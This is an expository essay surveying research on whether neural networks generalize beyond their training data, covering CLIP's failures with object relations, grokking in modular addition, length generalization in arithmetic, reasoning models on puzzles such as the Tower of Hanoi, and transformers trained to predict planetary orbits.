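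These results count against the idea that CLIP could recognize things it had never encountered, which the term "zero-shot" can seem to imply. They are weaker evidence on whether a concept, once learned, holds in unfamiliar conditions. Rare concepts may also be harder to learn, since telling a wormsnake from other small brown snakes takes finer distinctions than telling a dog from a car. The comparison with the two-year-old is more informative. The child had already learned other words and needed to see only one tractor, while CLIP had seen millions of captions and still needed many examples of each new thing. On the learned-priors view, CLIP's earlier experience should have reduced the number of examples it needed for later concepts, but for this kind of training the reduction was evidently small.

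### Which object is behind which

A network can recognize a chair from any angle without representing what is behind it. To tell "cube behind cylinder" from "cylinder behind cube", it has to represent how the objects are related as well as which objects are present. Hume thought imagination could combine familiar ideas into new ones, such as a city with golden streets and ruby walls. Buckner argues that transformers can help explain this ability. He regards OpenAI's image generator DALL-E and its successors as perhaps the most impressive examples so far of a machine combining concepts according to the grammar of a sentence.

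In *Imagination is a Powerful Deceiver*, a commentary on Buckner's book for a 2024 meeting, the philosopher Daniel Weiskopf objects that such models combine concepts much less reliably than their best pictures suggest. His main evidence comes from Martha Lewis and colleagues, who tested CLIP on three kinds of phrase. With a single object and property, such as "red cube", CLIP was right more than 92% of the time on both training and new combinations. With two objects, such as "red cube and blue sphere", it was right 27% of the time on training combinations and 31% on new ones. With relations, such as "cube behind cylinder", the figures were 27% and 0%.

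A network that scores low even on the training combinations has failed to learn the relation at all, rather than learned it and failed to extend it. In a follow-up study that Weiskopf describes, Zhang and Lewis tested different versions of CLIP in a world of three shapes and four relations. After further training, some versions scored 100% on the training combinations but 0% on everything else. Those networks had presumably memorized which caption went with which picture. A score of 0% is worse than guessing, so they must have rated a wrong caption above the right one every time.

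Other systems also had trouble with relations between objects. Conwell and Ullman asked people whether 1,350 images made by DALL-E 2 matched their descriptions, which specified relations such as one thing hanging over another or one character helping another. On average, people said the image matched only 22% of the time. DALL-E 2 did well on "child touching a bowl" but poorly on "monkey touching an iguana", which suggests that some of its successes depended on familiar scenes. Kamath and colleagues tested 18 vision-language models, which take both images and text, on simple spatial relations, and almost all of them scored at or near chance. CLIP's internal representations did not separate a relation from the objects in it, so the difference between its representations of a mug on a table and a mug under a table did not predict the same difference for a bowl.

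One likely cause is CLIP's training task, which is to pick the right caption for an image from many unrelated ones. If only one caption mentions a cube and a cylinder, recognizing the objects is enough, and training doesn't reward the network for working out which is behind. If this explanation is right, an empiricist could fix the failure by changing the data and the task. Weiskopf acknowledges that different training data bring such models closer to human performance, but he argues that empiricists who want to explain human minds must use training data that resemble human experience, and that adjusting the data until the model succeeds may break this rule.

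That is a fair constraint on a theory of the mind, and Buckner accepts a version of it, but it doesn't limit what learned systems can do. Weiskopf also concludes, more broadly, that no known kind of transformer looks likely to explain everyday human imagination. Most of his evidence concerns CLIP and the image generators built on it, and vision-language models now combine properties, positions and negation in ways that CLIP could not.

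### Easy questions about pictures in 2026

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) includes a question that shows a group of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. To answer, a model has to connect a position with an object, notice that a property is missing, and count. Another question asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Both are simple for people, but several models from different companies get them wrong. The five best models still answer 96% to 98% of the exam's questions correctly on a single try. Because the exam also includes text puzzles and arithmetic, these scores are only indirect evidence about how well models handle relations like "behind".

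The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, wanted to measure how reliably models do easy things. They wrote new questions that each test one basic skill. They kept a question if people could answer it easily, at least one of five models from spring 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries, and the failure looked absurd for such a capable system. The final exam has 544 questions across 20 skills, grouped into 136 families of one original question and three variations. Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that the variations differ in wording, objects or layout.

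The main score counts a family only if the model is consistently right across repeated tries and all the variations. The five best of the 18 models averaged 85.8% on this measure, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. All five could solve every family at least some of the time. The weaker models were much less consistent. In the worst case, the share of families a model solved at least sometimes was 80 percentage points higher than the share it solved consistently.

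A model that answers 97% of questions correctly, with errors scattered at random, will get four in a row right only 0.97⁴ = 89% of the time. Occasional slips, which people who can count also make, would be enough to produce most of the drop. So the best models' consistency scores do not show that they learned to answer one version of a question and could not transfer this to the next.

Vision accounted for 73% of wrong answers. Letting the models reason for longer helped far less with pictures than with text and symbols, perhaps because further reasoning cannot recover a detail the model missed. The exam deliberately collects the kinds of question that models tended to get wrong, so it exaggerates how often they fail on easy questions in general. *HumanSightBench* (2026) avoids this by establishing, independently of how models perform, that people can solve its tasks. Its 2,876 questions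 range from reading text in images to following moving objects, and it too finds that models are consistently weak at tasks people do easily.

The gap between models and people can be much wider when a task requires going over a picture bit by bit. In July 2026, *An Exam for Active Observers* gave six leading models 85 problems, such as counting the separate regions in a drawing. The best model, GPT-5.5, solved 10.6%, while three people averaged 96.1%. Claude Fable 5, which was strong in reasoning and coding, solved 3.5%. Newer models have since replaced these, so the scores may be out of date.

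There are two main explanations for models' failures to count regions, and neither involves distance from the training data, since the task needs no unusual objects or styles. A moderate empiricist can say that the models lack a general ability to move attention over a scene and keep track of where it has been. A nativist can answer that people count regions easily because they divide any scene into separate things without learning how. One could test these explanations by giving a model better control over where it looks, but no built-in knowledge of objects, and seeing whether it then counts regions as well as people do.

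## Sums, puzzles and programs larger than the training examples

Researchers can find out what a network has learned more easily with sums than with photographs, because every sum has one right answer and they can list every training example. They can also inspect the internal computations of a small network to check whether it uses a general method or has stored the answers.

### A network that adds with angles

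Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2 because five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add on a clock with 113 hours, numbered from 0 to 112. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, and the network trained on 30% of them. It soon got all its training sums right but still did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, its accuracy on the remaining 70% climbed to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late jump grokking.

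Each number reached the network as a separate symbol, with nothing to indicate that 51 comes after 50. By examining the weights, Nanda and colleagues worked out that the network had learned to place the numbers around a circle and add their angles. On an ordinary 12-hour clock, its method for 9 + 5 would go like this:

1. Turn each number into an angle, represented by a sine and a cosine. The 9 is at 270° and the 5 is at 150°.
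2. Combine the two angles with rules such as cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B. The result is 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°.
3. Compare this angle with the angle of every possible answer by taking the cosine of the difference. The cosine is 1 if the angles match and smaller otherwise. The 2 is at 60° and scores 1, while the 3 is at 90° and scores 0.87.

On a clock with 113 hours, neighbouring numbers are only about 3° apart, so an answer that is off by one would score 0.998, against 1 for the right answer. The network widens this gap by using five circles, on which each step from one number to the next covers 14/113, 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 of a full turn. The right answer scores 1 on every circle, for a total of 5, while an answer that is off by one totals about −2 if all the circles count equally. When Nanda and colleagues removed the components for these five circles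 from the network's output, performance fell to chance, but removing everything else improved it slightly.

*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) extends the result to multiplication, showing that the network turns it into addition. On a clock with seven hours, for instance, every number except 0 is a power of 3. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, their product is 3⁵, which is 5 on this clock. The network only has to add the exponents. Earlier analyses had found no simple pattern because they used terms suited to adding the numbers themselves.

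The network found its method with little help. During training, a procedure called weight decay kept shrinking the network's weights. At first the network mainly memorized. The circular method then developed gradually, while accuracy on the other sums hardly changed. That accuracy jumped only when weight decay cleared away the memorized answers, which needed larger weights. Without weight decay or some similar constraint, the networks never grokked. A preference for small weights is an inductive bias, but it contains no information about numbers or circles, so this example supports the general-capacities view. A nativist would instead build the circle in, as *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) does to skip the memorizing stage. Other methods are also possible, since changing the training settings can lead networks to learn different circuits, according to *Uncovering a Universal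 Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025).

However, the test sums came from the same table as the training sums. Each number appeared first in about 34 training sums and second in about as many. The test included no new numbers, and the network has no symbols for any. The network learned a general rule for the table, but only used it to fill in sums missing from the training set.

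### Longer sums

No table can list every sum in ordinary addition, because numbers can always get longer. The addition experiments described earlier tested length generalization, the ability to handle inputs longer than those in training. They showed that this ability depends heavily on how the network encodes position.

A transformer processes all the symbols in its input at once, so it needs separate information about their order. Many transformers use positional embeddings, which are learned lists of numbers that mark each place in the input. If no training input is longer than 40 symbols, the embeddings for later places may go untrained. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) avoided this by placing training problems at varying points along the input. Their networks still did no better than chance on sums five or more symbols longer than those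 in training.

The remaining difficulty is finding the right digits. To write the hundreds digit of the answer, the network has to find the hundreds digit of each number, and the positions of these digits depend on how long the numbers are. Zhou and colleagues argue that a way of calculating positions learned on inputs of 20 symbols will probably not work on inputs of 50.

Networks did much better on some other tasks. Those that learned to count through sequences of up to 50 numbers could do the same almost perfectly with 100. Networks that learned to copy up to 40 symbols could copy 50, provided no symbol occurred twice. When the sequences consisted of just two symbols in varying order, the networks failed at longer lengths. For a person these are the same task, but a transformer can copy a sequence without repeats by looking up the symbol it has just written and writing the one that came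 next. With repeats, this lookup is ambiguous, so the network has to keep track of exact positions.

Zhou and colleagues explain the pattern with RASP-L, a small programming language limited to operations that a transformer can easily learn. RASP-L programs have no loops, and they can compare positions or step to a neighbouring one but cannot do other arithmetic on them. Zhou and colleagues conjecture that a transformer will probably generalize to longer inputs if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length and the training data are varied enough to rule out shorter programs that only work on short inputs. The conjecture fills a gap in Goldblum and colleagues' argument from simplicity by specifying a language in which a rule has to be simple for a transformer to prefer it.

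The conjecture is only a rule for predicting results. It does not imply that a trained network contains the program, and *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) describes the hard tasks only as ones for which no RASP-L program is known. But the conjecture did lead to successful changes in how sums are written. Writing the answer from the units digit upwards makes carrying simpler, and putting a letter before each digit to mark its column removes the need for position arithmetic. With both changes, most networks trained on more than 40 digits could add 50-digit numbers perfectly, even when a carry ran through the whole sum, as in 381 + 619 = 1,000. With the letters but the usual order of digits, networks failed on such sums until Zhou and colleagues added more long carries to the training data.

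In *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024) built the column labels into the network. Their Abacus embeddings give all units digits one label, all tens digits another, and so on. The researchers again wrote the numbers in reverse order. Networks trained for one day on a single graphics processor, with numbers of up to 20 digits, reached up to 99% accuracy on 100-digit sums.

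For this to work, the network must also learn to use the labels for the later columns. McLeish and colleagues therefore started the labels at a random number between 1 and 100 during training. The units digit might have label 1 in one batch of sums and label 73 in another. The networks thus trained on all the labels up to about 120, although no number had more than 20 digits. They could then add numbers of up to about 120 digits, but McLeish and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot go beyond the labels used in training.

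The network learned from examples how to add digits and pass on a carry, and it applied this to sums five times as long as any it had trained on. But people built in the knowledge that digits in the same column belong together. In Marcus's formula, this knowledge counts as an innate format of representation. Buckner would ask how widely it applies. The labels also helped with multiplication and with sorting numbers, but they work only for digits, so they are more specialized than an operation like taking a minimum.

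Looped transformers use a more general prior. They run the same layers repeatedly, with more repetitions for longer problems, and this design doesn't build in anything about columns. When McLeish and colleagues combined looping with their labels, accuracy on sums longer than those in training rose from 92.9% to 99.1%. Looping can be fragile on its own. *Position as Probability* (2025) lists one looped method that adds perfectly with the planned number of repetitions, but its accuracy drops to zero with more or fewer.

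Engineers had to supply the column labels, but this does not show that such knowledge must be innate. Children usually learn to line up columns from a teacher, and in the experiment by Cai and colleagues, earlier training on text and code helped a model add longer numbers.

### The dispute over reasoning models

Reasoning models are language models that write out a long chain of steps before they answer. This should help with long problems, because each step can be simple. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested several of these models on puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg along the way. The player moves one disk at a time and can never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ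 − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on puzzles of different sizes. The models solved small puzzles, but past a certain size their accuracy fell to almost zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, the decline began at seven or eight disks. Near that point the models also started to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the solution procedure did not help. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

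Familiarity with a puzzle also seemed to matter. In River Crossing, pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make more than 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi, but in River Crossing it made a mistake after about four, even in a puzzle with an 11-move solution. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web. If they are right, this result fits the interpolation view.

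Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that some of the River Crossing puzzles have no solution. Six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three people, yet the models scored zero for failing to do it. Lawsen also cited a model that broke off a Tower of Hanoi solution, saying the full list would be too long. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that prints the moves, several models solved the 15-disk puzzle, which takes 32,767 moves, with very high accuracy. These trials were preliminary and too few for firm statistics.

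In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the unsolvable puzzles and all Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They pointed out that most models had already failed River Crossing with three pairs. In the Tower of Hanoi, the first mistake came long before the models reached their output limit, at around move 40 of 255 with eight disks. Lawsen accepts that the collapse begins well below that limit but attributes this to models stopping early, which cannot explain an illegal move.

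In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated both tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi from about eight disks, even when they kept its answers short by asking for a few moves at a time. In River Crossing, however, it reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat that held four. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that held three, where very few sequences of moves work, so the size of a puzzle was a poor guide to its difficulty.

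Small, occasional errors could produce the collapse in the Tower of Hanoi, just as they could explain most of the drop in consistency scores on *Humanity's First Exam*. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time, however many disks there are, has a 73% chance of making every move correctly with five disks, 28% with seven, 8% with eight and 0.003% with ten. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested a similar idea by asking models for the opening moves of a ten-disk puzzle, with the disks relabelled at random so that a memorized solution would not work. Accuracy collapsed as the number of moves grew, and a model of accumulating random errors fitted the decline.

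Shojaee and colleagues tested whether the collapse came from the random sampling that language models normally use to choose each next word. It persisted when they turned the sampling off. This rules out one source of errors, but a model can also make mistakes without randomness. Stronger evidence against a constant error rate is that Claude 3.7 Sonnet went wrong before move 50 with 12 disks, but only after move 100 with 10.

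The accuracy of somewhat newer models still collapsed when they had to write out every move. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, on nine kinds of puzzle. Accuracy often fell by more than 50% beyond a certain size, and improvement on one kind of puzzle did not carry over to others. Utsho and colleagues reason that a model following a real algorithm would get worse gradually, so a sudden drop points to pattern matching. But their own formula for the Tower of Hanoi implies that a model following the right algorithm with occasional mistakes would also get suddenly worse, since each extra disk doubles the number of moves. Stronger models have since replaced the ones they tested.

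Size matters much less when the model writes code, because the same short program solves the puzzle for three disks and for fifteen. Shojaee and colleagues object that programs for these well-known puzzles are probably in the training data, so a model that produces one may not have understood anything. This is a fair criticism of Lawsen's test, but it would not apply to a model that wrote a correct program for an unfamiliar puzzle.

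Models also break rules on puzzles too small for errors to build up much. Kumar and Cohen (2026), in *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners*, asked DeepSeek V3 for a path between two rooms on an 8 × 8 grid. With only the instructions and a map, 16% of its plans stayed on the grid and did not go through walls. Adding 20,000 characters of complete solutions to similar problems raised this to 21%. Kumar and Cohen then found early mistakes in the model's attempts at 60 practice problems and added the correct results for those steps to the prompt. With about 2,000 characters of these corrections, 89% of plans were valid, compared with 59% for the best other method. The model could evidently respect walls, but did not do so reliably with only the map and the rule. Each correction concerned a particular square, so the improvement may come more from added facts about the grid than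 from a better grasp of the rule.

### Reasoning steps in an artificial world

The training data of large commercial models are mostly secret, so it is hard to know how new a puzzle is to them. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, therefore trained language models from scratch on strings of letters and two operations. One operation replaces each letter with the one 13 places along the alphabet, so that APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so that APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each task applies two operations in a row, and the model writes out its steps before the answer.

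The models were right every time on combinations from training. Models trained on three of the four possible combinations scored 0.01% on the fourth. The models scored zero when the test included an operation missing from training. Models trained on the two operations in one order and tested on the other always gave the right answer, but their written steps were always wrong. They had presumably repeated the familiar steps, since the order doesn't affect the final string. Zhao and colleagues also varied the length of the strings, the number of steps and the format of the prompt. They conclude that this kind of reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution.

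They support this with a theorem that the expected error on new cases is at most the error on the training examples, plus a term that grows with the distance between the training and test distributions, plus a small term for the limited number of examples. The theorem guarantees good performance when the distributions are similar, but does not imply bad performance when they differ. If the distributions have no cases in common, as with sums of up to 20 digits and sums of 100 digits, the upper limit is higher than the worst possible error, so it doesn't rule out any level of performance.

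McLeish and colleagues' networks did very well on that kind of test. Different positional embeddings gave very different results with the same training sums, which is evidence against Zhao and colleagues' hypothesis that success depends on the distance between the distributions rather than on the architecture.

Training in the artificial world also did little to favor learning how to combine operations. With only two operations, a model can fit the training data just as well by learning each combination separately. When Zhao and colleagues added enough examples of the missing kind to make up 0.015% of the training data, the models quickly learned to handle it. This suggests that they had already learned most of what the new task required.

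### Programs at a known distance

Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, measured exactly how far each test case was from the training data. Their networks receive 1,000 points on a curve and must write a short program, in effect a formula, that produces the curve. A network that answers "x × x" has also extended the parabola correctly to x = 3, although people supplied multiplication and the other operations, such as sine and square root. The researchers generated every usable program with up to six operations, about 7 million.

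They measured both syntactic distance, which is how differently two programs are built, and semantic distance, which is how much the shapes of their curves differ. The programs x × (x + x) and x × x + x × x, for example, differ in structure but produce the same curve.

Density generalization means handling subpopulation shift, where the kinds of case stay the same and only their proportions change. Voigt and colleagues trained networks on sets of a million programs, chosen for variety in structure, behaviour or both. They tested each network on new programs chosen in each of these three ways. The table shows the share of new programs that the networks solved on the first try.

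| Variety in the training programs | Test: structure | Test: behaviour | Test: both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 18.4% | 13.2% | 15.5% |
| Behaviour | 10.6% | 30.5% | 9.9% |
| Both | 19.5% | 18.9% | 19.3% |

The networks trained for variety in behaviour did very well on their own kind of test but solved only about 10% of the programs in the other two. Training for both kinds of variety raised this to about 19%. The training sets were the same size, so the improvement came from a better choice of examples. However, these networks solved far fewer programs in the behaviour test than the networks trained for variety in behaviour alone.

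Support generalization means handling cases outside the range that the training data covers. For each measure of distance, Voigt and colleagues trained networks only on programs from the 80% nearest the centre and tested them on the outer 20%. The networks did as well on unfamiliar curves as on familiar ones, solving 13.1% in both cases. On unfamiliar structures, the score fell from 18.8% to 13.0%, a relative drop of about 30%. Larger networks did better, but each further gain of the same size required multiplying the computing power, and the gap between familiar and unfamiliar structures widened.

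Voigt and colleagues conclude that the networks mostly blend what they have learned from nearby examples. When the test programs differed in kind from the training programs, the ones the networks solved were closer to the training data, on average, than the ones they failed. Bonnasse-Gahot had found a similar pattern with images. But if the interpolation view is right, accuracy should fall outside the training region, and it did not fall for unfamiliar curves. The networks could produce new behaviour from familiar structures, and even with unfamiliar structures they kept about 70% of their accuracy.

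These small networks wrote each program directly, without reasoning steps. With ten attempts, the networks trained for both kinds of variety solved 47% of the programs in the matching test instead of 19%. A computer can check each attempt against the 1,000 points, so a system that searched its own guesses could find many of these extra solutions. Such a search would be a simple form of test-time adaptation.

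## Planetary orbits and the law of gravity

A formula can predict where a curve goes next without explaining what produces the curve. In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, which is enough to predict its position very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between masses, and his law also explains the tides and falling stones. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer that had learned to predict orbits had also learned Newton's law.

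Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and recorded the positions at intervals of a week or six months. They trained a transformer to predict the next position from the earlier ones. In new solar systems, its mean squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating the planet's last position. A hundred steps ahead, it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

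### The inductive bias probe

To find out what the transformer had learned besides prediction, Vafa and colleagues examined how it generalized when it learned something new. Their method, the inductive bias probe, relies on fine-tuning, which means training an already trained network further on new data. It has four steps:

1. Choose a world model, which assigns a state to every input. For orbits, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies.
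2. Generate many small data sets in which the answer depends only on the state. For orbits there were 100 sets of 100 examples, and each set used a different weighted sum of the numbers in the state.
3. Fine-tune a separate copy of the network on each set.
4. Give all the copies the same new inputs. If the network generalizes by state, inputs with similar states will get similar predictions, and inputs with different states usually will not.

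For the probe, Vafa and colleagues compared the network with an oracle, a simple model that receives the true state directly. The probe does not mark predictions right or wrong, because several generalizations may be consistent with the same small data set. The transformer did poorly, making similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in very similar ones.

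They also gave it a more familiar task. Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its star as

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer to predict the forces on the planets of our own solar system, with the true force supplied at 1% of the points. Its predictions for the other points were poor. They then fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, and described its predictions by symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. For one sample of systems, the search returned

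F ∝ [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] × 1/(1/r + m₂)

For another sample it returned F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which does not contain the distance. No simulated planet had more than a thousandth of the Sun's mass, so this formula gives about 0.54 for every planet at any distance. Three more samples produced three more formulas, none of them close to Newton's.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer relies on piecemeal rules of thumb and behaves as if it made up a new law for each sample. But all five formulas describe the predictions of the same fine-tuned transformer. The formulas may differ only because no short formula fits those predictions. In that case, the transformer would still have failed to generalize by Newton's law.

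The oracle in this test averaged the forces from the two training cases with the most similar states. Symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions in all five samples. Simple interpolation was therefore enough once the right variables were available, and the transformer's difficulty was in finding or using them.

One of the variables, the planet's mass, is hard to infer from an orbit because it barely affects the planet's path. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two known forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data. They trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, where both masses affect the motion. This model did no better, and the formula recovered from its predictions was F ∝ m₁/eʳ.

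Three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also did badly in a small trial, although their training data presumably covered Newton's law. They received a planet's positions and the strength of the force at 10 of 450 moments, and had to fill in the rest. The prompt mentioned a planet and the Sun but not that the numbers were forces. In a single informal trial described in *Can LLMs accelerate science?*, Panchekha gave ChatGPT Pro simulated observations of the sky, presented as readings from a "nanocircuit". The model tried a combination of two circles, which amounts to planets circling the Sun, but did not arrive at ellipses. Companies have since replaced the models used in both trials.

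### Positions on a line and on a board

Vafa and colleagues also applied the probe to networks trained on two kinds of move sequence. In one, an agent steps left, steps right or stays put on a line of up to five positions. The other consists of games of Othello, played on a board of 64 squares. With a limited number of states and yes-or-no answers, the probe yields two scores:

respecting state = P(same prediction | same state)

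distinguishing state = P(different predictions | different states)

Vafa and colleagues rescaled both measures so that a score of 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A network that always gives the same answer respects state perfectly but does not distinguish states at all.

On the five-position line, every network's top prediction was always a legal move. Yet the transformer scored only 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing it. An LSTM, an older kind of network that reads its input one symbol at a time, scored 0.78 and 0.92. In Othello, the transformer predicted legal moves more than 99% of the time and scored 0.70 and 0.62. The networks seemed to track only as much of the board as they needed to predict legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned one to reconstruct the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places, but its board still had the same legal moves as the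 real one.

The Othello results also give a reason not to rely too heavily on the probe. A transformer trained on Othello games scored lower for distinguishing boards than one not trained on any, 0.62 against 0.84. But after both were fine-tuned to predict which player had more pieces, the first was right 96% of the time and the second 75% of the time. Vafa and colleagues found that networks with better probe scores generally did better on such new tasks. Still, the transformer trained on games had learned something about the board that it could use for a new task despite its mediocre score, as the learned-priors view predicts.

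### Ellipses without forces

For one planet and a heavy star, Kepler's and Newton's methods predict the same path. A Keplerian fits an ellipse to the planet's past positions and continues along it. A Newtonian works out the acceleration *a* from the force at the current position and takes a small step forward in time, Δt:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + a × (Δt)²

The two methods differ when a second star passes nearby and the planet leaves its ellipse. Someone using Newton's law only has to add the second star's force. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa says Newton's contribution was a set of ideas that generalized to new tasks.

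Vafa and colleagues gave the transformer only solar systems with one star. They left out the planets' pull on one another and calculated the orbits with Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's place on its ellipse at any time. Every training orbit was therefore an ellipse, and a network could predict all of them without representing a force. The data fitted more than one rule, as with the curve outside its observed range.

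Kepler's rule is itself an abstraction. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) contrasts it with a smooth curve fitted to Mars's changing position in the sky. The curve only describes the observations, while Kepler derived them from an elliptical orbit specified by a few numbers, such as its period and elongation. In *JEPA-Anything* (2026), another network trained on simulated orbits learned one of Kepler's other laws, that an orbit's frequency is proportional to its size to the power −1.5. The fitted power was −1.4991.

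Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, showed that a transformer can learn either kind of rule. They first found a flaw in the original design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each its own symbol, with nothing to indicate which intervals were neighbours. Even after training, the network represented space only roughly, so it could hardly calculate distances, let alone forces.

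Liu and colleagues made three changes. They entered the coordinates as ordinary numbers, so that nearby points gave the network similar inputs. They added random noise to the past positions during training, which trained the network to correct small errors before they built up. They also varied how many past positions it could use. To see what each network represented, they measured how well a weighted sum of its internal values could reproduce a given quantity, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

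The network given 100 past positions encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly, at 0.998, and the force less well, at about 0.9. The network given only two encoded the force at 0.999 and the ellipse at about 0.9. The network with the longer history also made better long-range predictions, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Kepler's method of fitting an ellipse therefore worked better for the task the networks were trained on. Liu, in *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, compares this to people predicting where a ball will land without solving Newton's equations.

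A preference for recent events is domain-general enough for an empiricist to accept. But Liu and colleagues chose a history of two positions because they knew that Newton's equation requires two. A network with so little history can hardly predict the next position without calculating something equivalent to the acceleration. The star's mass was also the same in every simulation, so the network could not learn how the force depends on it. Liu and colleagues speculate that a force-based network would cope with situations unlike its training.

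More specific knowledge can also enable a network to recover the law of gravity. Vafa and colleagues cite an earlier network that did this from orbits after its designers had built in Newton's laws of motion. This result fits the core-knowledge view better, although those laws apply to all forces and do not include the formula for gravity.

### Whether fine-tuning hides what a network knows

Fine-tuning a network to test what it has learned also changes the network. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment with the trained transformer's weights frozen, and fitted only a weighted sum of its internal values to the true forces. In 50 test sets with conditions outside the training range, the predicted forces had a correlation of 0.91 with the true ones. When they fine-tuned the whole network instead, the correlation was 0.05.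 A weighted sum of the raw inputs reached only 0.45, so the network had already computed much of the conversion from positions to forces.

Internò and colleagues found that fine-tuning had weakened the network's encoding of speed and distance. They attribute this to narrow data, since every star in their copy of the fine-tuning set had the same mass. This is a good explanation for the result on our own solar system, which has one star. It fits the larger force test less well, because Vafa and colleagues report that the star masses in that test ranged from 0.5 to 5 solar masses.

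The result shows that the network contained information about force, but not that it had learned Newton's law. The frozen network's predictions were still off by about 25% on average. The formula recovered from them added a 1/r² term to a remainder, whereas Newton's law multiplies 1/r² by the masses. Vafa and colleagues had also pointed out that researchers can often read a quantity from a network's internal values even if the network does not use it.

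Whether a network can use new facts in other tasks also depends on the fine-tuning task. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained a transformer on seven kinds of question about 5,075 real cities, such as the distance between two of them or the angle formed by three. The questions identified cities by code numbers, not coordinates, yet the network's internal values came to form a recognizable world map. Park then added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic. The network could answer the other kinds of question about these cities after learning about them mainly through angles, but not after learning about them mainly through distances, although it started from the same map in both cases. A failure after one kind of fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks a general model.

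### More varied motion

Liu also suggests training networks on more kinds of motion. Newton's laws cover both elliptical orbits and chaotic systems, in which tiny differences grow quickly, but continuing an ellipse does not work for chaotic systems. Park's experiment supports the idea that variety narrows the choice of rules. Networks trained on a single kind of question about the cities formed quite different internal maps, while those trained on two or three kinds formed similar maps, even when they had no kind of question in common. The network could not learn to tell whether two lines between cities cross when trained on that task alone, but it could when trained on any other task as well.

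Variety also helps with forecasting. *Towards a Physics Foundation Model* (2025) trained one transformer on many physical systems, mostly involving fluids, with no physics built in. The transformer could use examples in its input to predict flows with unfamiliar boundaries and even kinds of phenomena absent from its training. But narrow experience also allows some transfer. In *Transformers for dynamical systems learn transfer operators in-context* (2026), small transformers trained on a single system could forecast unfamiliar ones, at least better than simple methods such as predicting the average.

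However, seeing several forces separately is not enough for a network to predict their combined effect accurately. *Learning Compositional Latent Structure with Vector Networks* (2026) trained networks on groups of five bodies that moved under gravity, drag, springs or a magnetic-type force, but only one at a time. Forces add, so a network that had learned each one as a separate cause could have combined them. All the networks did well on single forces, but their errors rose substantially with two, and further with three or four.

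This is roughly what a moderate empiricist should expect from narrow experience. A network that sees only ellipses can form a general concept of an ellipse and apply it to new solar systems, but little in its data would lead it to a cause that also operates elsewhere. Newton could also compare the Moon's motion with that of falling bodies on Earth. A fairer test of whether a network can abstract his law would train it on orbits, falling bodies and groups of stars that pull on one another, then have it predict the forces in an arrangement it had never seen.

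## Infants, newborn chicks and video models that expect objects to persist

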